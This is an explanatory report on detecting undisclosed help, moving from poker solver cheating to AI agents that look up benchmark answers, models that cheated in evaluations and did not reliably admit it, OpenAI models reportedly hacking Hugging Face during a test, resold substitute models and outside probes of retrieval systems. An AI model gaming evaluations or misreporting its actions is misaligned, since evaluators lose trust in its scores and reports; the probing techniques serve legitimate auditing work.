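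The acceptable error rate depends on the penalty. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles sports disputes, requires "comfortable satisfaction" that an athlete broke the rules. Regan interprets this as 99% to 99.9% confidence and favours 99.5%, or one wrong decision in 200. To meet his standard in the poker example, the site would need a threshold slightly above 4.5, which would catch only about 60 of the 500 solver users. It could still use a lower threshold to decide whom to investigate or warn.

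Regan's example can overstate the odds that a high-scoring player cheated. He considers 30,000 online chess players, of whom 2% cheat, and compares the 600 cheats with the one honest player who would exceed a z-score of 4 by chance. He concludes that the odds that someone with that score cheated are 600 to 1, however many cheats the test catches, because a less sensitive test also gives fewer honest players a high score. But if a z-score of 4 really means one honest player in about 31,574, that rate doesn't depend on how many cheats the test catches. If the test caught only a tenth of them, the odds would be about 60 to 1, because 60 cheats would exceed 4 for each honest player who did.

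The figure of one in 31,574 also assumes that the site knows how well each player should do without help. Suppose the site tests 1,600 hard decisions and expects a player to agree with the solver 80% of the time, but the player agrees 82% of the time without help. This player would exceed a z-score of 4 in about one in 53 tests. If 1,000 of the honest players were like this, the site would wrongly flag about 19, six times as many as it would expect to flag by chance among all 99,500 honest players.

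Those errors would affect some of the best honest players. Barry Carter of PokerStrategy.com wrote in 2020 that some high-stakes players must play so close to equilibrium that they would set off "a less sophisticated security system". Checking more hands would make these errors more common. With 6,400 hard decisions, the same player would have an average z-score of 4, and the site would wrongly flag them about half the time.

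Ignoring the dependence between decisions causes another error. If Regan's 10–15% reduction applied to poker, an uncorrected score of 4 should be 3.4 to 3.6, and 16 to 34 of the 99,500 honest players would reach an uncorrected 4 by chance.

Sites also test people more than once. If a site tested each player's latest hands every month, it would produce about 38 false flags a year on average, even with a perfectly calibrated threshold of 4. Miller reports that GGPoker's 2026 security measures add a system that flags unusually high win rates. It will flag some honest players during lucky runs. If staff examine only those hands, the results will look even more suspicious, so a fair follow-up would use hands from another period.

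### Secrecy and the right to answer

Operators say that publishing their methods would help cheats avoid detection, and they are partly right. A cheat who knew that a site tested large pots separately could use the solver only in medium-sized ones, and one who knew the exact threshold could limit their use of the solver to stay below it. A site therefore has good reason to keep its thresholds and its choice of hands secret.

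Players have objected that sites keep secret both the names of banned players and the evidence against them. In 2022 the professional Chance Kornuth complained that sites ban cheats, hide their identities and distribute the money "as they see fit", and he called for a public blacklist. A blacklist would warn other sites and future opponents. But if a site published the names of all 400 flagged players in the earlier example, it would label about 100 honest people as cheats. The case for naming players is much stronger once they have seen the evidence and had a chance to respond.

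Showing an accused player the evidence gives away much less than publishing the detection method. The site could identify the hands, the pauses and any matching solver lookups without revealing how it found them. The player might be able to explain a lookup, for example by showing that a coach had used the account. An outside reviewer could examine the full method in confidence. Explainable tests, which Regan prefers, also help the accused player, because a score that nobody can explain is hard to contest.

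Sites could also publish more totals without helping cheats. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports that the site closed about 126,000 accounts for fair-play violations in November 2025 and banned 16 titled players. Publishing these totals doesn't expose the site's methods, but readers can't calculate its error rate from them. They would learn more if a site also published how many accounts it had tested, how many players appealed and how many won. Even then, the share of successful appeals would understate the errors if innocent players couldn't see enough evidence to defend themselves.

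The QQPK case shows how an open investigation can work, although it concerned bots. An anonymous analyst examined 24 million player-hands from the site's tournaments, concluded that bots had played more than 70% of them, and published 11,469 suspected account names so that others could check the work. As a control, the analyst applied the same filters to a PokerStars database of similar size and found no matches. Much looser filters matched three accounts there, all apparently ordinary recreational players.

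The control makes it less likely that the filters flag normal play, but some accounts on the list may still not have been bots, since QQPK's honest players may differ from those on PokerStars. Three days before the analyst published the results, QQPK had banned only 724 accounts, about a sixteenth as many as the analyst named, although it had records of every hand. It promised to repeat the analysis on those records.

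The analyst relied on third-party tracking software, which GGPoker now bars from running alongside its client. According to the news site Deadspin, cited by Mullan, GGPoker's security reasons for the ban are understandable, but it leaves few people outside the company able to examine its games. Customers who doubt GGPoker's enforcement will therefore find it harder to gather the hands needed to test it.

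## What undisclosed help have AI systems been found to use?

In online poker, the person who consults the solver is normally the one who hides its use. Help can enter an AI system at several points. A model may find an answer key by itself, or its developer may have supplied one. A reseller may pass the question to a different model, and a company may have people do the work. The table sorts the best-documented cases by who knew about the help.

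| Case | Helper | Who knew | Who had not been told | How it came to light | Did it break a stated rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents taking tests | Answers or fixes on the web | Often nobody, at first | The evaluator | Logs of the agent's steps | Sometimes |
| Agents entered on a leaderboard | Solutions or test files supplied with the agent | The developer, in at least one case | The organisers | Checks by other users | Yes |
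| Resold models | A different model | Presumably the reseller | Customers and their readers | Published code and outside tests | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Elon Musk's posts | Perhaps nobody, in advance | Users who didn't open the search record | The search record | No clear rule |
| Nate, a shopping app | Human contractors | The founder, according to prosecutors | Investors, customers and most employees | Outside scrutiny, then a criminal case | Yes, if the charges are true |

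### Agents that find the test answers

AI companies compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Many benchmarks are on the web, so an agent (a model that can use tools such as search over many steps) may come across the answer key while researching a question. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, calls this search-time contamination.

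Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks in May and June 2025. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. They logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any page's address pointed to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

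The agents reached such a copy on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA. The paper's headline figure of about 3% is therefore too high for SimpleQA.

The check missed copies on other sites and didn't confirm that a page contained the answer. The agents' written reasoning is stronger evidence. In one example, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copied dataset and submitted that one instead.

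The official versions of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face are open only to approved users, but other people had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep test questions out of training data.

Han and colleagues reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, because those questions might have been easier than the rest. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, apparently in percentage points. Since they made up only 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, a fall of that size would lower the overall score by about half a point, which could change the order of two closely matched models but not much more.

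Search helped the agents far more than Hugging Face did. It roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and most of the gain remained when the site was off limits. Some of the remaining gain may still come from leaked answers. Scores fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, which suggests that later copies or discussions were helping. (Perplexity's date filter relies on information that some pages lack, so this test was imperfect.)

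Han and colleagues ran agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with search switched on and gave them the same prompts as models without search. None of the agents broke a stated rule. They almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### When does a leaked answer matter?

An agent may find a copy of a benchmark without seeing the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three types of contamination:

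- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that suggests a dataset or a collection of exam questions.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent retrieves the question's wording, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent retrieves both the question and the answer.

They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose steps are all visible, on six medical benchmarks. They found explicit answer leaks on about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA and 24% in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that many websites have copied. Another language model judged whether each page gave the answer away. On one benchmark where people had also labelled the leaks, this model caught 83% of them and raised no false alarms.

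After a leak, the agent often switched to the leaked answer. On MedMCQA, the accuracy of its provisional answers rose from 19% at the step where the leak occurred to 79% at the next step. The 19% figure counts steps without a provisional answer as wrong, so it understates what the agent could have done alone. Finding the question without the answer did not consistently help.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, but this figure is doubtful. It appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where the search results contained no suspicious address. But answers leaked on only three questions, so they can have added at most about two points. The rest of the gap may be because the two groups of questions differed in difficulty.

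On MedMCQA, a larger sample, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with a leaked answer and 85% of the others. If both groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 percentage points to the overall score.

Leaks can also be common but make little difference to scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test built from US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Someone who saw only the list of visited pages could easily overestimate how much the agent had depended on them.

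Auditors can measure how much an AI system relies on undisclosed help by planting the help themselves. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes an audit that gives agents either a correct value or a matching incorrect one, then checks whether their scores depend on which one they receive.

### What evaluators found in their own logs

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and in November 2025 published examples of cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a solution online, and one in which the older model o3 did so.

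In SWE-bench Verified, AI agents try to fix real bugs in public software. Programmers have already fixed these bugs, so newer versions of the code contain the answers. When CAISI tested o3 on 498 tasks, it successfully used a newer version twice. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed, and o3 also used it to look up the fixes.

Staff checked each successful case by hand, though CAISI warns that its automated search may have missed others. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI also discusses the Scale AI study but reports the 15% fall without saying that the fall applied only to contaminated questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, this omission makes the effect look about 30 times as large as it was.

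Whether these lookups count as cheating depends on the definition. CAISI includes any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent, even if no instruction ruled it out, and doesn't try to judge whether the model should have understood that intent. This definition is sensible for deciding whether a score is valid, but it doesn't establish that a model disobeyed anyone. CAISI recommends clear rules in task prompts, which would make it easier to tell when a model has disobeyed.

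Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower definition: an agent cheats if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute had tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates cover all kinds of attempted cheating, including attacks on computers outside the task, so the rate for looking up solutions can be no higher.

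AISI also asked the models what they had done. The models did not reliably acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore relied on an automated monitor that searched records of the models' actions. It says that its staff also review transcripts by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating inflated its published results.

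In July, Fortune (2026) reported the most extreme case of the year, in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test after correctly working out that the site held the solutions.

### Coding agents that copy known fixes

Companies that build coding agents have found the same problem in their own products. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company became suspicious when its agent jumped to first place on a leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. The test files still contained the software's version history, and the agent had found the reference solution there. Poolside removed the history, but a review of sample runs revealed other shortcuts.

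Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, compared models' scores on standard tests and on a stricter version that limited access to known fixes. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of the standard tests and 82.0% of the strict ones. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap, a result the company had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

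Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a software vendor's account of Cursor's work, reports that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving an existing fix. But the model's score fell by only 14 points under the stricter conditions. A model that passed 80% of the tasks and needed every lookup would have lost about 50 points. Opus 4.8 could probably have solved many of these problems without copying, much as Gemini could answer most of the medical questions without search.

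### Developers who supply the answers

The agents in these cases found the answers themselves, but some developers gave their agents extra help on Terminal-Bench, a public leaderboard for agents that work through a computer's command line. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1, which is unlikely to have been an accident. The organisers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock publicly apologised.

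QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the folder of tests for each task as part of its setup. QuantFlow said this was left over from its internal testing code. The organisers removed the agent but invited the company to resubmit, so they evidently considered an innocent explanation possible.

ForgeCode is harder to classify. Its agent begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several cases it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The organisers set those runs' scores to zero but did not announce a ban.

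Terminal-Bench now reserves the word "cheating" for developers who alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agents information about specific tasks. If an agent finds a solution online by itself, the organisers call it "reward hacking" and score that run zero. Developers must also submit a record of the agent's steps for every successful run. Organisers can use these records to see whether a solution came from the web, though a dishonest developer might try to submit an incomplete one.

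### A different model under a famous name

Researchers usually access a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions and receive answers. Each request specifies a model, but whoever runs the service decides which model replies.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models where the original companies don't sell them, often at a lower price. The resellers use their own accounts and don't document where the answers come from.

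To find out how widely researchers used shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues began with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects whose published code called language models through an API, 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, added any new resellers and repeated the search. In all, they found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

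The count of 187 papers is a minimum. The 23% is a better indication of how common the practice was, but it comes from a small sample at two conferences. The published code contained the resellers' web addresses but still used the official model names. Someone who read only the paper would normally have assumed that the official model had produced the results.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, comparing patterns in the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the best match was not the advertised model, and in another three the answers differed substantially from the official version's. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

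In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so these don't look like attempts to save money. Careless routing or mistakes in the test may explain some of them.

All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on MedQA, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering, but they couldn't confirm this from outside.

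The tests ran between September and December 2025 and covered only three of the 17 services. They can't show which model answered the questions in any particular earlier paper, especially since resellers can change models without notice. Whichever model they served, the resellers broke the original companies' terms, which forbid resale. Where they substituted another model, they also misled their customers. Those customers may then have unknowingly misled their own readers. Zhang and colleagues don't treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself.

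### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reports in *Grok* that he reproduced this. He asked the chatbot which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. The record of its steps showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance and searched his posts on X, Musk's social network, before answering "Israel".

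The Decoder (2025) found that several users had replicated Grok's searches for Musk's views, which also occurred with questions about abortion and US immigration. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) said this happened "sometimes", and nobody seems to have measured how often. Willison mentions another user for whom Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

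xAI confirmed the behaviour on 15 July. It said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI had none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the model's instructions to require "independent analysis" instead of reliance on Musk's or the company's stated beliefs.

This fits what Willison had found. The instructions he obtained from Grok didn't mention Musk, and he thought the searches were probably unintended. When he asked who "one" should support, instead of who Grok supported, the chatbot searched more broadly and compared arguments from both sides.

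Users could expand the record of Grok's searches and read them, but someone who read only the one-word answer would not have known that Musk's posts were involved. No published rule appears to have forbidden Grok to consult the posts. But its instructions told it to look for sources representing all sides when a controversial question required a search, and searching for one man's posts fits poorly with that. The record doesn't prove that the posts determined the answer, since Willison didn't compare that answer with answers from the same model without search.

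### People doing the work of an app

Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app used AI to do this "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. Their press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

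According to the indictment, Saniger hid this from most of Nate's employees as well as from investors. He allegedly told staff to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that showed it and described the figures as a trade secret. In late 2021, he also had engineers build conventional bots to handle some purchases, though he had told investors that Nate didn't use them.

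Combs (2025) reports that the court documents also mention contractors in Romania, and that Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster in the Philippines. Customers would have struggled to discover the arrangement, because a correctly completed order looks much the same whether a person or a program fills in the form. The dashboard was much better evidence, but few people could see it.

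Prosecutors say that Saniger raised more than $40 million. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025), puts the amount at about $42 million and notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, filed a parallel civil complaint. The charges are allegations, and the press release doesn't include Saniger's response. Nate could have legally hired the same contractors if Saniger had told investors what they were doing.

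## Can questions from outside reveal hidden retrieval?

Most of the cases in the previous section were discovered because somebody had logs, source code or internal figures, but outsiders usually have only the service's answers. To test for retrieval from answers alone, they need a question that the service would answer differently if it fetched a document first. They work out what the model would probably say by itself, ask the question and compare the answer with their prediction.

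### Planting a fact

The clearest test uses a fact that the tester has made up and put in a single place:

1. Generate two random six-digit numbers.
2. Publish one on a new web page, as the catalogue number of an object in a museum that doesn't exist. Keep the other, for a second invented object, off the web.
3. Wait for search engines to index the page.
4. Ask the service for both catalogue numbers from a fresh account.

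There are a million numbers from 000000 to 999999, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. This is true even if the service guesses some numbers, such as 123456, more often than others, because the tester chose the number at random.

A right answer is therefore strong evidence that the service had access to the page. If one in 1,000 of a million services secretly searched the web, a test that catches 30% of those would catch 300, and about one of the other services would guess its number by luck. The odds that a service with the right answer had access would be about 300 to 1, even though secret searching is rare. Repeated attempts make a lucky guess more likely, but if 100 services each get ten tries, the chance of even one lucky guess is still only about one in 1,000.

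Even if the number appears in an answer, it may not have come from hidden retrieval. Some chat services reuse information from earlier conversations, so a tester who once pasted the number into the service has spoiled the test. If the page stays up for months, the number may enter a newer model's training data. An employee could also have looked up the page by hand, which would be a different kind of undisclosed help. If the service also gives the unpublished number, the test has a simpler flaw, such as a script that accidentally includes the answers in the questions.

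A wrong answer shows much less than a correct one. Search engines may not have indexed the page, or the service may search only for questions that its software classifies as needing it. The service may use a private store that doesn't include public pages. It may also find the number but refuse to repeat it, so a catalogue number works better than anything that looks like a password.

Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the service searches, and the test catches 30% of services that do. One wrong answer lowers that probability only to 41%. Wrong answers about five separate pages would lower it to 14% if each page had an independent chance of exposing a search. But the failures often have a common cause. If the service reads only a private store, for example, tests using pages on the open web will all fail, however many the tester tries.

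### Two planted-content tests on a real product

Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, tested Perplexity this way in 2025. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes how they bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, added a robots.txt file asking automated visitors to stay away, and blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity publicly identifies as its own. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it still gave detailed information about what was on them.

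The test revealed that Perplexity was retrieving documents by a route it had not declared. The retrieval itself was already public, since Perplexity openly sells a search product. Because Cloudflare controlled the sites, its staff could also see who visited. Besides the declared crawler, they saw one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and came from internet addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across Cloudflare's network, they attributed 3–6 million requests a day to this undeclared crawler and 20–25 million to the declared one.

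When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler, Perplexity's answers drew on other sources and lacked details from the original pages. This makes a lucky guess an even less likely explanation. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but anyone with a spare domain can repeat the test.

Corral and colleagues also tried this test on ChatGPT, which read the robots.txt file and stopped without fetching the page. This showed that ChatGPT had a tool for fetching pages, but a tester who looked only at its answers might have concluded that it had none. A planted page should therefore allow automated visitors unless the tester is checking whether the service obeys a ban on them.

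A planted page can also show how an AI system obtained a document. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, describes a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl. Reddit says that Perplexity reproduced the post's contents within hours, and concludes that Perplexity or one of the other defendants must have copied them from Google's search results.

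That conclusion depends on whether the post was unavailable everywhere else and how hard its contents were to guess. After an earlier legal demand, Perplexity denied scraping Reddit's data, according to Built In's *Reddit Isn’t Just Suing Perplexity*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the claims proceed, so no court has yet decided whether they are true. A tester could extend Reddit's design by putting a different number on each of several pages, one open only to Google, another only to Microsoft's Bing, and so on. The number in the answer would then show which search engine the content came through.

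### Comparing answers with and without retrieval

A tester can plant a fact in a company's private store only if the company lets customers or suppliers add documents. Otherwise, the tester has to look for the store's influence on answers to ordinary questions. *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents RAG-ID, a set of six probes for this purpose.

They built the test services themselves, pairing each of six language models with each of three large stores of Wikipedia or web passages. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and several smaller open models. Each service answered questions both with and without its store, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how well the probes did when the tester knew which model and store the service might be using. By default, the tester asked ten questions and took the majority result.

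| What the tester does | What suggests retrieval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions with known answers | The answers are right | At most 67% |
| Reads the probabilities that the service reports for its words | They resemble those of answers based on documents | Above 60% |
| Measures how predictable the answer is to GPT-2, an older model | It is less predictable | 50–92% |
| Compares the answer with one from the same model running alone | The two differ | Above 90%, often near 100% |
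| Tells the service to ignore any documents it has received | The answer changes | 50–91% |
| Adds "The CEO of Apple, Tim Cook, asks:" to confuse the search | The answer changes | 50–89% |

Correct answers are weak evidence of retrieval because a good model may already know them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts from two articles, GPT-4o answered 43.5% correctly by itself and 42.5% with the store.

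The best probe compares the service with a second copy of the model that the tester knows has no access to documents. The tester puts the same question to both, then uses another program to convert each answer into a list of 384 numbers. Answers with similar meanings produce similar lists, and the program scores their similarity, with 1 for a perfect match. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on HotpotQA, two answers without retrieval had an average similarity of 0.92. The average fell to 0.53 when the service retrieved documents. The tester sets a threshold between these averages and treats any score below it as a sign of retrieval.

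This works even if the service searches in an unusual way, as long as the tester knows the model. Changing the search component, the number of passages it returned, or the wording of the passages before the model received them had little effect. In tests with GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-3-8B, the probe also detected, with 94% to 99% accuracy, two designs that can retrieve several times during one answer.

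### When the tester doesn't know the model

An unfamiliar model is a much bigger obstacle. A tester without a copy of the service's model has to compare the service's answers with those of several other models and use the closest match. Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding one of the six models and comparing its answers with those of the other five. Accuracy fell to between 46% and 76%, so in the worst cases the probe did no better than chance. When they hid the store but not the model, accuracy stayed above 95% in 17 of 18 cases.

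Oddly, the probe was more accurate when Jiang and colleagues hid both the model and the store than when they hid only the model. With both hidden, its accuracy was between 56% and 99%. With GPT-5, a newer model outside the original six, it was between 74% and 83%. The researchers suggest that more varied questions helped when the store was also unknown.

The services' instructions probably also made retrieval easier to detect. The model had to answer from the retrieved passages and reply "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. When the tester didn't know the store, the questions came from other collections, so the retrieved passages would often have been irrelevant. A service that replies "I don't know" to a question that similar models can answer is easy to spot. A commercial service might instead fall back on what the model learned in training, which would make it harder to detect.

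False alarms are also more likely outside the laboratory. The two versions of each test service had nearly identical instructions, so little except retrieval could make their answers differ. A real company may add long hidden instructions, train the model further or set it to vary its wording more. Any of these changes can make the service's answers differ from those of the tester's copy, and the tester could mistake the difference for retrieval. Jiang and colleagues didn't test any live products, so they give no false-alarm rate for them.

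As with solver users in poker, a test would raise many false alarms if few services secretly retrieved documents. If ten of 100 services did so, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest would flag eight correctly and 18 wrongly. This makes RAG-ID more useful for choosing which services to examine further than for accusing a particular company. A tester who could first identify the model behind a service would do better, though identifying it is itself difficult.

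### Is one's own text in the store?

Someone who suspects that a service has copied their writing can use the text itself to test specifically for that copy. In *S-RAG*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the service the first half of a passage and ask it to write the rest. If the service's store contains the passage, the search component will probably find it, because the first half closely resembles the whole. The model then has the exact continuation in its context and assigns high probabilities to those words.

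Many words are easy for almost any model to predict, such as "of" after "because" in some sentences, so a high probability for one of them is weak evidence of what the store contains. S-RAG uses an older language model, GPT-2 XL, to find the words in the second half that are hardest to predict, and tests only those. For each one, the tester supplies the passage up to just before it and records the probability that the service assigns to that word.

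The tester also needs to know what these probabilities look like when a passage is in a store and when it isn't. In S-RAG, the tester therefore builds a practice system with some passages in its store and similar ones outside it. For each passage, the tester counts how many of the probabilities fall between 0 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The tester then trains a classifier to separate the two groups using these counts and applies it to the real service.

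Zeng and colleagues tested this on conversations between doctors and patients and on travel posts from Reddit, with equal numbers of passages inside and outside the target store. With the open model LLaMA 3 8B, S-RAG was right 94.1% of the time for the medical conversations and 86.2% for the travel posts. The results with GPT-4o mini were similar. The practice system could use a different language model or passages from another subject with only a modest loss of accuracy.

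Asking the service whether the text was among its documents gave the right answer about 74% of the time with LLaMA 3. The service's operator can easily block that question. When Zeng and colleagues told the model not to answer questions about what it had retrieved, accuracy fell to about 50% for the medical conversations, no better than guessing. S-RAG still achieved 83.6% on those conversations.

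Rewriting the user's query before the search was a better defence for the travel posts, where it reduced S-RAG's accuracy to 73.2%, probably because a reworded first half resembles the stored passage less closely and the search sometimes misses it. S-RAG also works only on services that report word probabilities, and many chat products show just the text. The standard version cost only about two cents per travel passage with GPT-4o mini.

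A high score may not indicate retrieval if the text is famous or widely copied, because the model may have memorised it during training. Memorisation matters less in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, where the passages inside and outside the store came from the same collections and were about equally likely to have been in the training data. A writer can make a similar comparison by holding back some unpublished passages in the same style and testing the model on both these and the published ones. A diary entry that has appeared on only one website is better evidence than a well-known poem.

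### Which search component is behind the answers?

A tester who knows that a service retrieves documents may next want to know what it uses to find them. Most modern systems use an embedding model, or retriever, which converts the query and each stored passage into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. A company might advertise a good retriever and run a cheaper one. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents TellTail, a method for identifying the retriever from outside.

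The test was run on 53 retrievers, one at a time. The tester had access to 19 of them for comparison. If the service was using one of the other 34, the right answer was "unknown". A tester who always said "unknown" would be right 64% of the time, which is a more useful baseline than zero.

The easiest case is a service that shows the passages it retrieved in order of relevance. The tester asks 20 ordinary questions and collects all the passages returned. The tester then has each candidate retriever rank the collected passages for the same questions, and looks for the one whose rankings always match the service's. When the service showed at least its top two passages for each question, this method identified the retriever or correctly returned "unknown" in all 53 trials. When the service showed its top ten, one question was enough.

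Other services list a few sources in no particular order, which reveals less. With three unordered passages visible, 20 questions all about *Harry Potter* gave the right result in 69.8% of trials. TellTail, which uses questions designed to produce different results under each candidate retriever, was right in 94.3%.

A program makes such a question by adding a string of 30 tokens (words or parts of words), which may look like nonsense, to harmless text. It chooses the tokens so that one candidate retriever places the whole question close to an unrelated passage in the store. That retriever should then return the passage, while the others should return something about the harmless text. The program has to avoid words from the target passage and words with similar meanings, because a question that mentioned wizards might lead every retriever to *Harry Potter* and so fail to tell them apart.

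The same idea works when the service shows only its final answer. The tester asks it to describe the documents it has received, adds an unrelated subject such as George Washington, and ends with tokens chosen to steer one retriever towards *Harry Potter*. On average, 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about *Harry Potter* with the intended retriever, compared with 3.8 with other retrievers. The tester sends ten such questions for each of the 19 candidates and counts a candidate as a match if at least half of its questions produce answers about *Harry Potter*. This gave the right result in 49 of 53 trials (92.5%).

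Garra and colleagues then tried the method on their own installation of OpenWebUI, a popular program for asking questions about a collection of documents. They gave it the first *Harry Potter* novel and several computer science textbooks. TellTail was right in 44 of 53 trials (83%). It identified 16 of the 19 candidates and wrongly matched six of the 34 other retrievers to a candidate.

The main obstacle was that OpenWebUI uses a language model to rewrite questions before searching, which can damage the carefully chosen tokens. The tester tried to prevent this by first asking the program to leave the next message unchanged. Even so, the top three passages all came from the novel for 84% of questions with rewriting, compared with 96% without it. A second program that reordered the passages before the model received them made little difference.

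TellTail assumes that the service retrieves documents. If it doesn't retrieve any, the answers will probably not mention *Harry Potter*, and the result will be "unknown", the same as for an unfamiliar retriever. A match would suggest that the service uses retrieval, but all 53 services in the trials retrieved documents, so the results don't show how often a model without retrieval would produce a false match. The tester also needs to know a subject that the service's documents cover. The method may work less well on services that combine an embedding model with ordinary keyword search, which Garra and colleagues leave for later work.

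### Recent events and slow answers

Asking about recent news is easier than planting a page. The models in Kale's tests failed every question about later changes when they couldn't search. But a right answer shows only that newer information reached the service somehow. The company may have replaced the model with a recently trained one under the same name, or its software may add a daily news summary to every question.

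Many news questions are also easy to guess. If a tester asks who won ten matches between evenly matched teams, a service that guesses has a one in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If each match instead had a favourite with a 70% chance of winning, a service that always names the favourite has a nearly 3% chance of getting all ten right, and it is certain to do so if every favourite won.

It is much better to ask for the winning numbers in a lottery draw from the past hour. A draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, and an hour is too short for a company to train and release a new model. The numbers work like a planted fact, except that someone else publishes them, so the tester can't control where they appear or see who has visited the page.

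Response time is a weaker clue. A slow answer, like a poker player's pause, may mean a lookup or just a harder question. Even without a search, a model takes longer when it generates more text before answering, and response times also vary with demand from other users. A fast answer doesn't rule out a search either, because the service may have stored its answer to an earlier, identical question and can return it almost at once.

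Some of the variation in response times is random, and a larger sample can reduce its effect. If a search adds 0.8 seconds and response times otherwise have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the tester needs about 200 questions that should trigger a search and 200 that shouldn't to reach a z-score of 4. If only a tenth of the first group triggers a search, the average difference shrinks to 0.08 seconds, and the tester needs about 20,000 questions in each group.

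Mixing the two kinds of question in random order keeps changes in server load from skewing the comparison, but it doesn't help if one kind is harder. The tester can match the questions for difficulty and answer length, but a small remaining difference could easily produce a timing gap as large as 0.08 seconds. The company could also hide the signal by delaying every answer slightly.

### Help that leaves little to find

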